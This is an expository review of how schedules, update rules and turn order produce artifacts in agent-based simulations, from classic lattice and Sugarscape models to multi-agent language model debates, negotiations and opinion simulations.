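# How scheduling and turn order shape outcomes in multi-agent language model simulations

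## What is a schedule, and which choices does it contain?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which a researcher writes rules for individual agents, such as people or firms, lets them interact, and records what the population does. Social scientists have used such models since the 1970s to study questions such as how neighbourhoods segregate or how opinions spread. Since about 2023, many researchers have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make the agents' decisions. For each agent, the model receives a written prompt describing who the agent is and what has happened so far, and the model's reply becomes the agent's next action. Researchers have reported that such agents cooperate, collude on prices, and settle on shared norms or opinions.

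Every multi-agent language model simulation needs a schedule, which is the full rule for who acts when, what each agent can see at that moment, and how actions take effect. The schedule is usually just a few lines of code around the agents, but it can change the result. A result caused by the schedule rather than by the social mechanism under study is a scheduling artifact. Comer (2014), in *Who Goes First?*, observed that every model contains such a rule, explicitly or implicitly, and that some designers never consciously choose it. For example, a programmer who loops over a list of agents has already chosen a schedule. To ask whether a finding of cooperation or collusion would hold under a different schedule, we first need to know which choices a schedule contains.

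### Observing, acting, updating

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop in Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for such simulations. Agents receive observations and produce actions, both as English sentences. An agent called the Game Master, named after the storyteller in tabletop role-playing games, receives an attempted action, such as "Alex makes breakfast", and decides what happens as a result. It then updates the facts it tracks, such as how much money Alex has, and sends out new observations.

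An activation is a single call from the program to an agent to observe and act. A step is one tick of the simulation's clock, and it may activate only some of the agents. *ScaleSim* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that in large simulated societies only a small fraction of agents were waiting on the language model at any moment, while the rest were carrying out actions they had already chosen. An agent may also observe without acting. In Concordia, for example, the Game Master may send an agent several observations before it asks for an action.

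### The separate choices

A schedule's first choice is which agents act in each step. *Agent Scheduling in Opinion Dynamics* (Weimer, Miller and colleagues, 2019) catalogued the schedules of published opinion models and found wide variation with little justification. In two well-known models, agents listen only to others with similar views, but one model has every agent adjust at once to all such others, while the other has a single pair adjust per step. The paper also records whether an activated agent changes its own mind or somebody else's. For language model agents, this is roughly the difference between activating an agent to read a feed and activating it to post in one.

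How often each agent acts is a separate choice. A schedule can give every agent equal turns or let some act far more than others. The order in which agents act within a step is also a separate choice.

What an agent sees depends on its place in that order and on which earlier moves the program shows it. *Parallel API*, a page in the documentation for PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent test environments, explains that a program can split a simultaneous turn into sequential turns, as long as each agent observes only the previous cycle. The computer then runs the agents one by one, but no agent sees the moves others have already made in the current cycle. The order of computation can therefore differ from the order of information, which determines whether a later agent learns of an earlier one's move.

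Finally, actions may take effect immediately or wait until everyone has chosen. If they wait, they can conflict. Mathieu and Secq give the example of a wolf that tries to eat a sheep that has moved away in the same instant. They suggest collecting all the actions first and then giving wolves priority over sheep. This is an example of a settlement rule, which decides what happens when actions chosen at the same time cannot all go ahead.

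When agents do several things per step, the schedule must also determine whether each agent carries out all its rules before the next agent begins, or all agents carry out one rule before any moves on to the next (Radax and Rengs, 2010, *Timing matters*). A simulation in which all agents talk and then all agents vote uses the second approach. This keeps the agents partly synchronized even if their order within each stage is random.

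### The common schedules

In a synchronous update, all agents base their choices on the same snapshot of the world, and those choices take effect together. Programmers usually write this in two passes. In *Agent Activation*, a tutorial for the Python agent-based modeling library Mesa, every agent computes its next state before any agent advances to it, so the order of computation makes no difference. Radax and Rengs object that this scheme presupposes an external clock, which most social processes lack. Their objection goes back to a 1990s dispute over cooperation on a grid.

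In a sequential update, agents act one after another within a step, and each sees the results of those before it. A fixed sequential schedule keeps the same order in every step, which can give whoever goes first a lasting advantage or disadvantage. A freshly shuffled schedule draws a new order each step, and every agent still acts exactly once. Shuffling is the default in NetLogo, which Radax and Rengs describe as the most widespread simulation environment, and Mesa's developers recommend it unless a model needs a fixed order. Shuffling evens out the advantage over many steps but does not remove it from any single step. It also leaves waiting times uneven, because an agent that goes last in one step and first in the next acts twice in a row.

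In random activation with replacement, the program draws one agent, lets it act, returns it to the pool and draws again. With n agents, a step is conventionally n draws, so some agents act twice or more and others not at all. The chance that a given agent gets no turn in a step is (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 35 per cent for ten agents and close to 37 per cent for large populations.

In an asynchronous update, agents act at separate, usually irregular times instead of in a common step. (Much of the older literature uses "asynchronous" for anything that is not synchronous, including a fixed turn order.) The standard method is to give each agent a Poisson clock, a random timer with a constant average rate. If the rate is λ, the gaps between an agent's activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. Comer, Loerch and Axtell point out in *Agent Activation in a Replication of the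 Zero-Intelligence Trader Double Auction Market* that giving every agent the same rate reproduces random selection. This is because an exponential timer has no memory. An agent that has waited a long time is no more likely to act next than any other, so each activation is a fresh random draw from the whole population.

An experiment in *Physics of Agents* (2026) applies nearly this scheme to language model agents that answer a question and exchange messages with their neighbours. Each agent updates at random moments, on average once every two steps and four times over the whole run. At each update, it reads the latest message from each neighbour, sends out its current answer and then samples a new one. About 2 per cent of agents should never update after their opening answer, because the Poisson probability of no updates is e^−4 when the average is four. In the synchronous version, every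 agent updates, and all agents read the previous round's messages.

In state-driven activation, an agent's own condition determines when it acts. Comer and colleagues ran one simulated market in which traders much richer or poorer than average made offers more often, and another in which they made offers less often. A language model agent can also state when it will next act. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), each reply includes the time at which the agent next expects to be active, and the program adds random noise to that time. Agents may not be good at this, however. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated email network respond far too readily. The best match to real traffic came from a Hawkes process, a random timer whose rate jumps after each event and then declines, which the researchers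 fitted to past email records. Events in the simulated world can also trigger activations. Pan and colleagues describe agents that follow a daily plan until they meet someone, which triggers a new call to the model.

### Two agents that copy each other

A small example shows how much can depend on these differences. Agent 1 last chose A, agent 2 last chose B, and each agent's only rule is to copy the other's last choice.

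Under synchronous update, both agents read the same snapshot, (A, B). Agent 1 copies agent 2's B while agent 2 copies agent 1's A, so the state becomes (B, A). The next step turns it back into (A, B), and the agents keep swapping forever without agreeing.

In a sequential update where agent 1 moves first, agent 1 reads B and switches to B. Agent 2 then reads agent 1's new choice and keeps B. They agree immediately on B, the original choice of the agent that moved second. If agent 2 moves first, they agree on A.

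The sequential and asynchronous schedules differ here only in which agent they activate first. A fixed order produces the same winner in every run (one complete execution of the simulation from one random seed). A fresh shuffle or random draws with replacement produce A in half of the runs and B in the other half. With Poisson clocks at rates λ1 and λ2, agent 1 acts first with probability λ1/(λ1 + λ2), so an agent three times as active as its partner adopts the partner's choice in three runs out of four. The more active agent has less influence in this example because the activated agent is the one that changes. If the activated agent instead imposed its choice on the other, the more active agent's choice would win in three runs out of four.

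The endless swap continues only if the agents act in perfect lockstep. If each agent occasionally skips a step at random, one of them eventually acts alone and the swapping ends. But larger models show the same pattern. *Modeling of Molecular Communication Channels* (2026), a tutorial from a neighbouring field, warns that synchronous updating on a grid can make sites flip at every step and form a checkerboard that exists only because of the update rule. Nowak, Grabisch and Sznajd-Weron found that an opinion model in which every agent is connected to every other produced cycles under synchronous updating but not when agents updated one at a time in random order.

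Turn order still affects the outcome when the cycles are removed. Suppose the choices are numbers, 0 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, and an activated agent moves halfway towards the other. Under synchronous update, both land on 0.5. Under sequential update with agent 1 first, agent 1 moves to 0.5, agent 2 then moves from 1 to 0.75, and further steps bring both to 2/3. If agents move a fraction m of the way each time, the starting value of the agent that goes second has a weight of 1/(2 − m) in the final agreement. This weight is 1 when m is 1, the pure copying case, and approaches 1/2 as m approaches 0. Because the agents converge smoothly in the sequential run, nothing looks wrong, even though the turn order has shifted the final number.

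### The options in Concordia

Simulation libraries offer these choices as settings, and the settings' names can mislead. The 2023 version of Concordia had two modes of turn-taking. In the first, agents act one after another and the game clock advances between their turns. In the second, all players take a turn "quasi-simultaneously" with respect to the main clock, but still in a specific order within each step. The Game Master sends a player an observation, prompts it for an action, works out the action's effects and updates the world before moving to the next player. A later player can therefore learn what an earlier one has just done, even though both actions have the same game time. The second mode is therefore a sequential update by the definitions above, despite being described as quasi-simultaneous.

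Users could also run the players' turns concurrently, which saves a great deal of time because the program otherwise waits for one model reply after another. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this option often leads to inconsistencies and tell users to turn it on at their own risk. The inconsistencies probably arise because two agents each act before the other's action has registered in the simulated world.

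By 2025 the library offered the choice as a set of "engines". *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a simultaneous engine for cases such as a market where all traders submit orders at the same time, and a sequential engine for turn-based interaction such as dialogue. It also describes fully asynchronous operation for settings like social media, where users act whenever they want. The release notes for version 2.0.0 of July 2025, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, list only the first two as engines, so the version a study used matters. In the sequential engine, the Game Master can also generate the turn order as it goes along, an option that older models mostly lacked. If a language model plays the Game Master in this setup, the model's output determines who speaks next.

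In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) propose a reporting standard that uses Concordia's three terms, simultaneous, sequential and asynchronous. Since "sequential" can mean either a fixed order or a fresh shuffle, they also ask for the order within each step. They scored 28 published language model simulations on whether an outsider could rebuild them from the paper and its linked materials. On a scale from 0 to 2, the items on scheduling and on how one step feeds into the next averaged 1.73. The items on the order in which the program issues its model calls and on randomness at the model provider's end averaged 0.90. These figures are rough, because one person did the scoring and each average merges two items. They suggest that authors mostly describe the schedule they intended and say much less about the order in which their code actually ran.

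### Two games

Much of the research on cooperation uses one of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives typical payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The public goods game extends this problem to a group. Each of n players receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than 1 but smaller than n and divides it equally among the players. With four players, ten tokens each and a factor of 2, each token contributed returns half a token to its contributor. If everyone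 contributes everything, each player ends with 20 tokens. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15.

Both games, in their standard form, assume that players choose without seeing what the others have just done, so a sequential update that reveals earlier moves changes the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish player would defect either way, but a player that responds in kind would match the move it saw. Tit for tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, copies the other player's last move, so two tit-for-tat players who start from one cooperation and one defection behave like the two copying agents described earlier. Under synchronous update they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points per round. Under sequential update they settle into permanent cooperation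 at 3 points each if the defector updates first, and into permanent defection at 1 point each if the cooperator does. The measured cooperation rate for the same two agents would therefore be 50 per cent under synchronous update and either 100 or 0 per cent under sequential update, depending on who goes first.

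## What did older agent-based models show about scheduling artifacts?

Researchers were arguing about schedules thirty years before anyone built a simulation with language models. The best-known argument began in 1992, when the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simple model in which cooperation lasted indefinitely. A year later, two researchers at Xerox in Palo Alto reran the model with a different schedule, and cooperation disappeared.

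### Cooperation on a lattice

Nowak and May put one player on each square of a grid. Each player either cooperates or defects with everyone and has no memory of earlier rounds. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of the online textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, describes the rule. In each step, every player plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of its eight neighbours and one with itself, and adds up its payoffs. It then compares its total with its neighbours' totals and adopts the strategy of whoever scored highest, with all players updating at the same time.

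Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0, so a larger b makes defection more tempting. If any player could meet any other, defection would take over. On the grid with b = 1.85, however, clusters of cooperators and defectors kept growing, colliding and breaking apart, and the share of cooperators stayed around 0.318 from most starting points. The share was so steady that it seemed it might be a universal constant, and the biologist Karl Sigmund took the results as evidence that territory favours cooperation among living things.

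Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), objected that most societies have no global clock that makes everybody act at once. They ran the model with synchronous and asynchronous updates, each time starting with a single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. The synchronous run reproduced the symmetrical pattern that Nowak and May had published. The asynchronous run updated at most one player at a time, using current scores, though the average player updated as often as in the synchronous run. Within about a hundred generations, every player in the asynchronous run was defecting, and the same thing happened from any starting pattern with at least one defector.

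The payoffs at b = 1.85 show why the schedule matters so much. A cooperator scores at most 9, when all eight neighbours also cooperate. A defector that touches five cooperators, such as one at the corner of a square block of defectors, scores 5 × 1.85 = 9.25, so it converts any cooperator next to it. Along a straight border, cooperators have the advantage, because a defector there touches only three cooperators and scores 5.55, while the cooperators facing it score 6. Under synchronous update, the whole front row of defectors switches to cooperation together, and the border stays straight as it advances.

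When players update one at a time, the first defector to switch to cooperating leaves a bump in the border. The defectors on either side of the bump now touch four cooperators and score 7.4, while their highest-scoring cooperating neighbors score 7, so these defectors no longer switch. The new cooperator scores only 4 and has two higher-scoring defectors beside it, so it goes back to defecting if it updates before they do. Cooperators therefore make little progress along straight borders, while defectors still gain at the corners. Nowak (2006) explains more generally in *Spatial Games* that random updating disturbs straight borders and that "irregular boundaries favor defectors".

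Huberman and Glance also ran a version in which players still updated at separate times but compared out-of-date scores. Cooperation returned, and more of it survived when the delay was longer. This suggests that cooperation depended partly on how current the players' information was, not only on whether they all moved at once. The results still differed from those of the synchronous version.

### The reply

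In 1994 Nowak and May, joined by Sebastian Bonhoeffer, responded with simulations under a wider set of conditions, and cooperation survived asynchronous updating in many of them. Grilo and Correia point out in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2008) that the three presented their results as pictures of the grid, which makes it hard to measure how much the change of schedule mattered.

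*Robustness and fragility*, a chapter of Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics, reports a later replication in which about 32 per cent of players on an 81 × 81 grid cooperate under synchronous update at b = 1.85, but none do when players update one after another in a freshly shuffled order. The chapter also cites a 1996 result by Mukherji and colleagues that cooperation disappears if only about 15 per cent of players don't update at the same time as the others. At b = 1.3, though, more than half the players cooperate in the long run under the shuffled order, even when players also no longer play against themselves, 5 per cent of updates are random, and mutual defection has a payoff of 0.1 instead of 0.

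At b = 1.85, each of those three changes is enough to make cooperation collapse under the original synchronous schedule. With 4 per cent random updates, the share of cooperators falls to about 15 per cent. With 5 per cent, it falls to about 3 per cent, and most of the remaining cooperators come from the random choices themselves. The 1992 result therefore depended on several assumptions, and the schedule was only one of them.

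Nowak's textbook treatment leaves out self-play, which shifts the thresholds, but the results are similar. Only clusters of cooperators can keep growing when b is below 8/5, and only clusters of defectors can when b is above 5/3. Between these values both can grow, and the population settles at roughly 30 per cent cooperators under synchronous update. At b = 1.59, just below this range, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators can invade a world of defectors even when the program updates one randomly chosen player at a time.

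Huberman and Glance were right that the ever-changing patterns and the constant share of cooperators at high temptation depended on all players updating at the same time. But they tested too narrow a set of conditions to support their claim that asynchronous updating generally leads to defection. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May were right that placing players on a grid can protect cooperation without synchronous updating, although the high-temptation result that started the debate still depended on it.

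Huberman and Glance had assumed that players always copy their best-scoring neighbour. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May also tried a rule under which players sometimes copy less successful neighbours, and Grilo and Correia used a version of that rule to measure the effect of asynchrony. In their version, the chance that a player copies a given neighbour is proportional to that neighbour's average payoff raised to a power d. A player choosing between a defector averaging 1.2 and a cooperator averaging 0.9 copies the defector 57 per cent of the time if d is 1 and 95 per cent if d is 10. As d grows without limit, the rule becomes strict imitation of the best. Grilo and Correia also varied b, the shape of the network, and the share of players that update in each step, from 10 to 100 per cent. They tested 7,040 combinations, running each 30 times with 2,500 players.

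In most of these combinations, cooperation rose as updating became less synchronous. Asynchrony reduced cooperation only when d was large, so that players nearly always copied their most successful neighbour. It made little difference whether the players updating at each step were chosen at random or by a fixed rota. Language model agents usually choose their replies with some randomness, so the 1993 collapse is a poor guide to how they would respond to a different schedule. It shows that the schedule can decide the outcome, but the direction of the effect depends on how the agents make decisions.

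The direction of the effect can also depend on the game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would most like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. EvoLudo's interactive tutorial *Cooperation in structured populations* describes a version in which each player cooperates with some probability. In this version, placing the players on a lattice or network promotes cooperation under asynchronous updating but inhibits it under synchronous updating.

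### Firms, neighbourhoods and families

Most social simulations already avoided lockstep, which left the narrower question of whether agents on an asynchronous schedule should each act exactly once per period or only once on average. Axtell (2000), in *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two in a model of how firms form. Its agents differ in how much they value income and leisure. They work in teams and leave to join or start another firm when that would make them better off.

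Growth rates vary less among large American firms than among small ones. The standard deviation of logarithmic growth is roughly proportional to firm size to the power −1/6, so a firm 64 times as large as another has growth rates that vary about half as much. Axtell's model matched this closely when agents acted once per period on average. When every agent acted exactly once per period, the exponent became about +1/6, so the larger firm's growth rates varied about twice as much as the smaller firm's.

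Axtell argues that equal turns speed up the decline of large firms. Once a few employees notice better jobs elsewhere, their colleagues find out in turn, and the firm collapses. When turns are random, some employees happen to be inactive during the decline and only later "look up from their desks" to find the firm in trouble. Their late departures slow the collapse. The equal-turns version reshuffled only half of the agent list in each period, so some of the difference could come from order carried over between periods, although Axtell's explanation doesn't require it.

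In the same paper's retirement model, Axtell varied the social network, not the schedule. Some agents imitate their friends' retirement decisions, and a common retirement age emerged much faster on a regular lattice of friends of similar age than on a random network. Changing the network and the schedule together would therefore make it hard to tell which one caused a difference in the results.

Radax and Rengs tested two well-known models for schedule effects and found that they differed greatly in sensitivity. In Thomas Schelling's segregation model, agents of two colours move house when too many of their neighbours are of the other colour. Radax and Rengs ran this model 100 times at each level of tolerance, under both equal turns and random draws with replacement. They measured how often agents moved and the extent to which neighbours shared a colour. The schedule made almost no difference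 when agents could move to any empty square. When agents could move only to an adjacent square, small differences appeared if they were very tolerant.

Their other test used Joshua Epstein's demographic prisoner's dilemma, in which agents wander a grid and play the game with others they meet. Successful agents have children and unsuccessful ones die. Radax and Rengs combined the two ways of giving out turns with the two ways of ordering the agents' rules (agent by agent or rule by rule), and ran the resulting four schedules in five settings from Epstein's original study, 100 times each.

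| Setting | Effect of changing the schedule |
|---|---|
| 1. No maximum age, mutual cooperation pays 5 | Similar numbers of cooperators and defectors |
| 2. Maximum age of 100 periods | Clear differences when each agent completes all its rules in turn |
| 3. As 2, but mutual cooperation pays 2 | Large differences under both ways of ordering the rules |
| 4. As 2, but mutual cooperation pays 1 | Changing either choice can drive the population extinct in almost all runs |
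| 5. Cooperation pays 5 again, half of children mutate | Little sensitivity |

Radax and Rengs conclude that sensitivity grows with a model's complexity. The table only partly supports this, because settings 2, 3 and 4 have the same rules and differ only in the reward for mutual cooperation. A simpler explanation is that a lower reward leaves the population closer to extinction, so even small differences in timing can make it die out. In the last setting, random mutation probably outweighs every other effect, as the researchers suggest.

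Comer replicated three published models from separate fields, ran them under various activation schemes, and found a similar mixture. Some differences were statistically significant but did not change the overall picture, while others substantially altered the outcomes or the model's behaviour. None of these studies offers a general rule for predicting which models are sensitive to the activation scheme.

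### Nine schedules for one system

Belgacem and Fatès (2012), in *Robustness of multi-agent models*, chose a system simple enough to show exactly where two schedules part ways. Its agents, called turmites, walk on a grid of two-coloured cells. A turmite flips the colour of the cell it is on, turns left or right depending on the colour it found, and steps forward. The researchers combined three orders of updating with three settlement rules for turmites that try to enter the same cell or an occupied one. They then checked which of nine schedules preserved three patterns:

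- The clock: an even number of turmites, starting side by side, return to their starting state at regular intervals. Four turmites take 60 steps.
- The glider: four turmites travel together in a straight line, two cells every 12 steps, leaving no trace behind.
- The stalemate: two turmites block each other forever.

| | Turmites may share a cell | Blocked turmites neither move nor turn | Blocked turmites turn but do not move |
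|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Clock, glider | None | Stalemate |
| Sequential, fixed order | Glider | None | None |
| Sequential, reshuffled each cycle | Glider | None | None |

None of the three patterns survives a change in the settlement rule. The glider does survive every change in the update order, so it would have seemed robust in a study that varied only the order.

To explain the table, Belgacem and Fatès traced individual encounters. In the clock, two turmites sometimes land on the same cell. Under synchronous update, both read the cell's colour before either flips it, and they leave in opposite directions. When they update one after the other, the first turmite flips the colour, the second reads the new one, and both leave in the same direction. This small difference grows until the pattern is lost. In the glider, the only conflict is between two neighbours that swap places,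 and the result is the same whichever goes first. Update order therefore matters when one agent's action changes what another reads before acting, or whether the other can act.

### Sugarscape and the problem of replication

If a published description leaves out the schedule, other researchers may be unable to reproduce the result even with all the agents' rules. Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell created in 1996, is an example. Its agents gather sugar on a grid, and in extended versions they also trade, have children, fight and pass on culture.

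Axtell recounts an attempt to use Sugarscape to reproduce political scientist Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. The team added Axelrod's rules to Sugarscape's culture component. The results looked similar, but statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the two programs were producing the same data. Sugarscape activated every agent once per period in a shuffled order, while Axelrod's model chose agents at random. The numbers matched only after the team switched Sugarscape to random activation. The team included the creators of both models, but outsiders without a description of the schedule could easily have concluded that Axelrod's result did not replicate.

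*Replication in Agent Based Models using Formal Methods and Multiple Updating Strategies* (Kehoe, 2017) gives the first complete specification of Sugarscape in a formal mathematical notation. Writing it exposed ambiguities that had made the original results hard to reproduce. Kehoe had to decide the order in which the rules apply, which form of asynchronous updating to use, and what happens when agents' actions conflict. For example, a synchronous version needs a rule that the original model did not, for when two agents want to move to the same cell.

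Kehoe then built the first synchronous version of Sugarscape and ran it alongside asynchronous ones. The aim was to make testing several schedules a routine part of replication, so that researchers can show that a result doesn't depend on any single schedule. This is more demanding than copying the original schedule, which can also reproduce any artifact that schedule caused.

Software defaults can change the schedule without anybody noticing. When Radax and Rengs compared simulation toolkits in 2010, NetLogo randomized the order of agents by default, while Repast kept the order of the agent list unless the programmer added a shuffle. Somebody who moved a model from NetLogo to Repast could have copied every rule and still changed the order from random to fixed.

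### Recurring patterns

False oscillation is the easiest pattern to recognize. In Nowak's version of the lattice game with b = 1.1, a lone defector scores 8.8, more than any cooperator. Under synchronous update, all eight of its neighbours copy it at once. The resulting block of nine defectors has too few cooperators to exploit, so the outer eight switch back in the next step, and the cycle repeats forever. If players update one at a time, the first neighbour to copy the defector reduces both defectors' scores to 7.7. Cooperators slightly further away score 8, so nobody else switches, and the population stays at two defectors. The cycle occurs only because all eight neighbours switch before any of them can respond to the others' choices.

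When agents compete for something only one of them can have, moving first is an advantage, and under a fixed order the gains can build up over the run. Axtell warns that a fixed order can also make two agents' behaviour correlated simply because one always acts immediately before the other. Shuffling removes this correlation only if it is thorough. In Axtell's tests, moving a quarter of the agents to random places gave only about half of all agents a new neighbour in the order. Giving 90 per cent of agents two new neighbours took more moves than there were agents, so programmers who want a full shuffle need a better method than moving agents one by one.

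Random order is an assumption about who acts first. *On Incentives and Updating in Agent Based Models* (Page, 1997) let the agents with the most to gain from updating go first. Compared with random order, this changed the path of the simulations and where they ended. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, this order made the outcome much more sensitive to the starting pattern.

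Agents can be activated at unequal rates even when the program treats them all alike. Axtell calculates that if 100 agents trade in randomly chosen pairs for 1,000 periods, with one pair trading per period, each agent trades 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4.43. By chance, some agents will trade more than twice as often as others. Researchers can also make the rates unequal on purpose. In *Activation Regimes in Opinion Dynamics*, Alizadeh and Cioffi-Revilla (2015) compared four asynchronous schemes in one opinion model. Two gave agents equal chances to act, and in the other two an agent's activity rate depended on its current state.

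Giving radical agents more encounters reduced the average number of extremists, and giving moderates more encounters increased it, possibly because each encounter can also change the agent's own opinion, as in the example of two agents that copy each other. No scheduling scheme was always best at producing consensus. Scheduling has also become an issue in research on pricing algorithms and on naming games, where agents try to settle on a shared word.

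Results that hold in only part of the parameter range are the hardest to detect. On the lattice without self-play, scores can take only certain values, so small changes in b usually make no difference. Nowak lists about ten values between 1 and 2 at which the ranking of scores changes and the synchronous model can start to behave differently. Comparing schedules at a single value of b therefore gives only weak evidence about what happens beyond the next threshold.

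Cooperation can depend on whether the share of players updating at once falls below a threshold. In many of Grilo and Correia's simulations, nobody cooperated when all players updated together. As the share updating in each step fell, cooperation stayed at zero until a critical point and then began to rise, sometimes sharply. That point was often close to 100 per cent, so cooperation appeared when only slightly fewer than all players updated together.

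## By what routes can order change what language model agents do?

The agents in older models followed simple rules, so a researcher could trace a scheduling artifact to one comparison of scores or the colour of one cell. The cause is harder to find with language model agents. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the schedule can affect an agent's decision only through the text of its prompt. Once the model has replied, the schedule can affect the simulated world only through what the program does with the reply.

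Order can change what agents do by four routes. An agent that acts later has read more (information). Agents that speak later respond in the terms set by the first message (framing). A model gives an item more or less weight depending on its place in the prompt (display order). When two actions conflict, the program has to choose between them (settlement). Several routes can operate at once and have opposite effects, so a researcher can't tell from a changed result alone which route was responsible.

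### Information

In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) had groups of three agents plan a day trip. On its turn, an agent could search the web, question another agent or propose an itinerary, which the other two then voted on. Kikuta set up 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict between the agents' preferences. Each meeting was run three times with the seats rotated, so that every agent spoke first, second and third with the same personality and wishes.

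When the agents had similar preferences, speaking position made no significant difference. When their preferences conflicted, even partly, they accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than from the first. Kikuta suggests that later speakers had learned from earlier proposals and votes. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for input, while later speakers often succeeded without asking. This supports the explanation, because the first speaker could apparently make up for its position by asking for the information it lacked. The disadvantage should also shrink in long meetings, since by its second turn the first speaker has read as much as the others.

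Speaking first can also make an agent reveal more. In *CalBench* (2026), agents schedule meetings while trying to keep their calendars private, and the first speaker has to suggest or rule out times before it knows how much the others will disclose. First speakers averaged 4.71 on the benchmark's measure of excess privacy loss, compared with 3.78 for later speakers. Their excess scheduling costs were almost identical, at 1.84 and 1.86, so measuring only those costs would have missed the order effect.

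Reading other agents' answers can settle an agent's own answer very quickly. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and answered again. In a control condition, the agents reconsidered the question the same number of times without seeing the others' answers. The researchers then took the cases where an agent had changed its answer and forced it to answer before writing any new reasoning.

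With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the agent's eventual new answer in 65.4 per cent of changes after debate, compared with 22.3 per cent in the control. The figures were 52.4 and 35.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5 and 12.6 per cent for Gemma-4-E4B. So in many cases the agent had effectively switched as soon as it read the other agents' responses. Telling agents to reason carefully after they see earlier moves may therefore do little to restore their independence.

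These percentages cover only answers that changed, and in some debates few answers change. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that agents ended with the option they started with in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. Three-agent debates produced no more change than two-agent debates. The information route probably matters less when an agent can work out an answer alone than when a good decision depends on what the others want, as it did in the travel meetings.

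### Framing

Framing also works through what later agents read, but it favours whoever speaks first. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker model debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds, with the stronger model speaking either before or after both weaker ones. To measure influence, they counted how often the stronger model's answer won on questions where the two models had disagreed when asked separately and the group chose one of their two answers.

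The strong model won 79.84 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 58.83 per cent when it spoke last, a gap of 21 points averaged over ten pairs of models and four sets of questions. Speaking last gave it more to read, so it should have done better there if having read more were all that mattered. Xu and colleagues compare the result to human teams, in which an early opinion can anchor the discussion. When they prompted the strong model to be less agreeable when speaking last, its influence rose by 9.55 points, nearly half of the gap, which suggests that it had been giving way to the weaker models' earlier messages.

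The groups' accuracy changed much less, from 66.43 per cent with the strong model last to 68.78 per cent with it first. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also found that changing the order brought limited gains in debates over logic puzzles. Accuracy is a weak test of framing, because a different agent can win the argument without the group getting many more questions right. In a simulation of opinions, no answer is correct, so the only result to measure may be which agent wins.

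Similar patterns appear in other tasks. In the two-sided debates of *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that opened won significantly more often than chance, whichever side it argued. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied agents negotiating over shared resources. In 12.9 per cent of rounds, an agent explicitly proposed what the other should take, typically in the first message, before the agents had exchanged any information. Agents often accepted these proposals even when a better division was available.

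In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language model buyers and sellers bargained over supply contracts. The correlation between the opening quantity and the final quantity was 0.911 across the 1,080 negotiations that the buyer opened, and weaker across the 1,080 that the seller opened. The buyer-first figure probably overstates how much the opening offer framed the outcome. Buyers with different private needs opened with different quantities, and those needs would have pushed the final contract in the same direction even if the seller had ignored the opening offer. A cleaner test would assign the opening offer at random.

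### Display order

A synchronous update removes the first two routes within a step, but display order remains, because at the next step the program still has to list everyone's messages in some order in each agent's prompt.

Language models are sensitive to where text appears in the prompt. Most process each word using only the words before it, which tends to favour early text. Models also tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. A bias towards early items is called primacy, and a bias towards late items is called recency.

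In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the order in which agents see each other's answers. Ten agents answered a question independently, then all read the others' answers and answered again. The researchers, who knew the correct answers, placed the agents that had them at the beginning or end of the list. Putting correct answers last raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 41.2 to 64.0 per cent with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, and from 87.2 to 90.4 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. Qwen-plus stayed at 94.0 per cent, where it had little room to improve, but gained 4.4 points on a harder geometry task.

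Zhang and colleagues also gave a model 40 correct answers followed by a growing number of incorrect ones. About 20 incorrect answers were enough to overturn the outcome roughly half the time, although correct answers outnumbered them two to one. If this happened in an opinion simulation, a minority could appear persuasive only because the program listed it last.

Other experiments found the opposite bias. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral filler. Four of the models tested changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 also favoured earlier items, but the size of the effect varied at least fivefold between versions of the prompt. In *Fragile Preferences* (2025), the direction of the bias depended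 on how good the options were, and with three options the models favoured the middle one.

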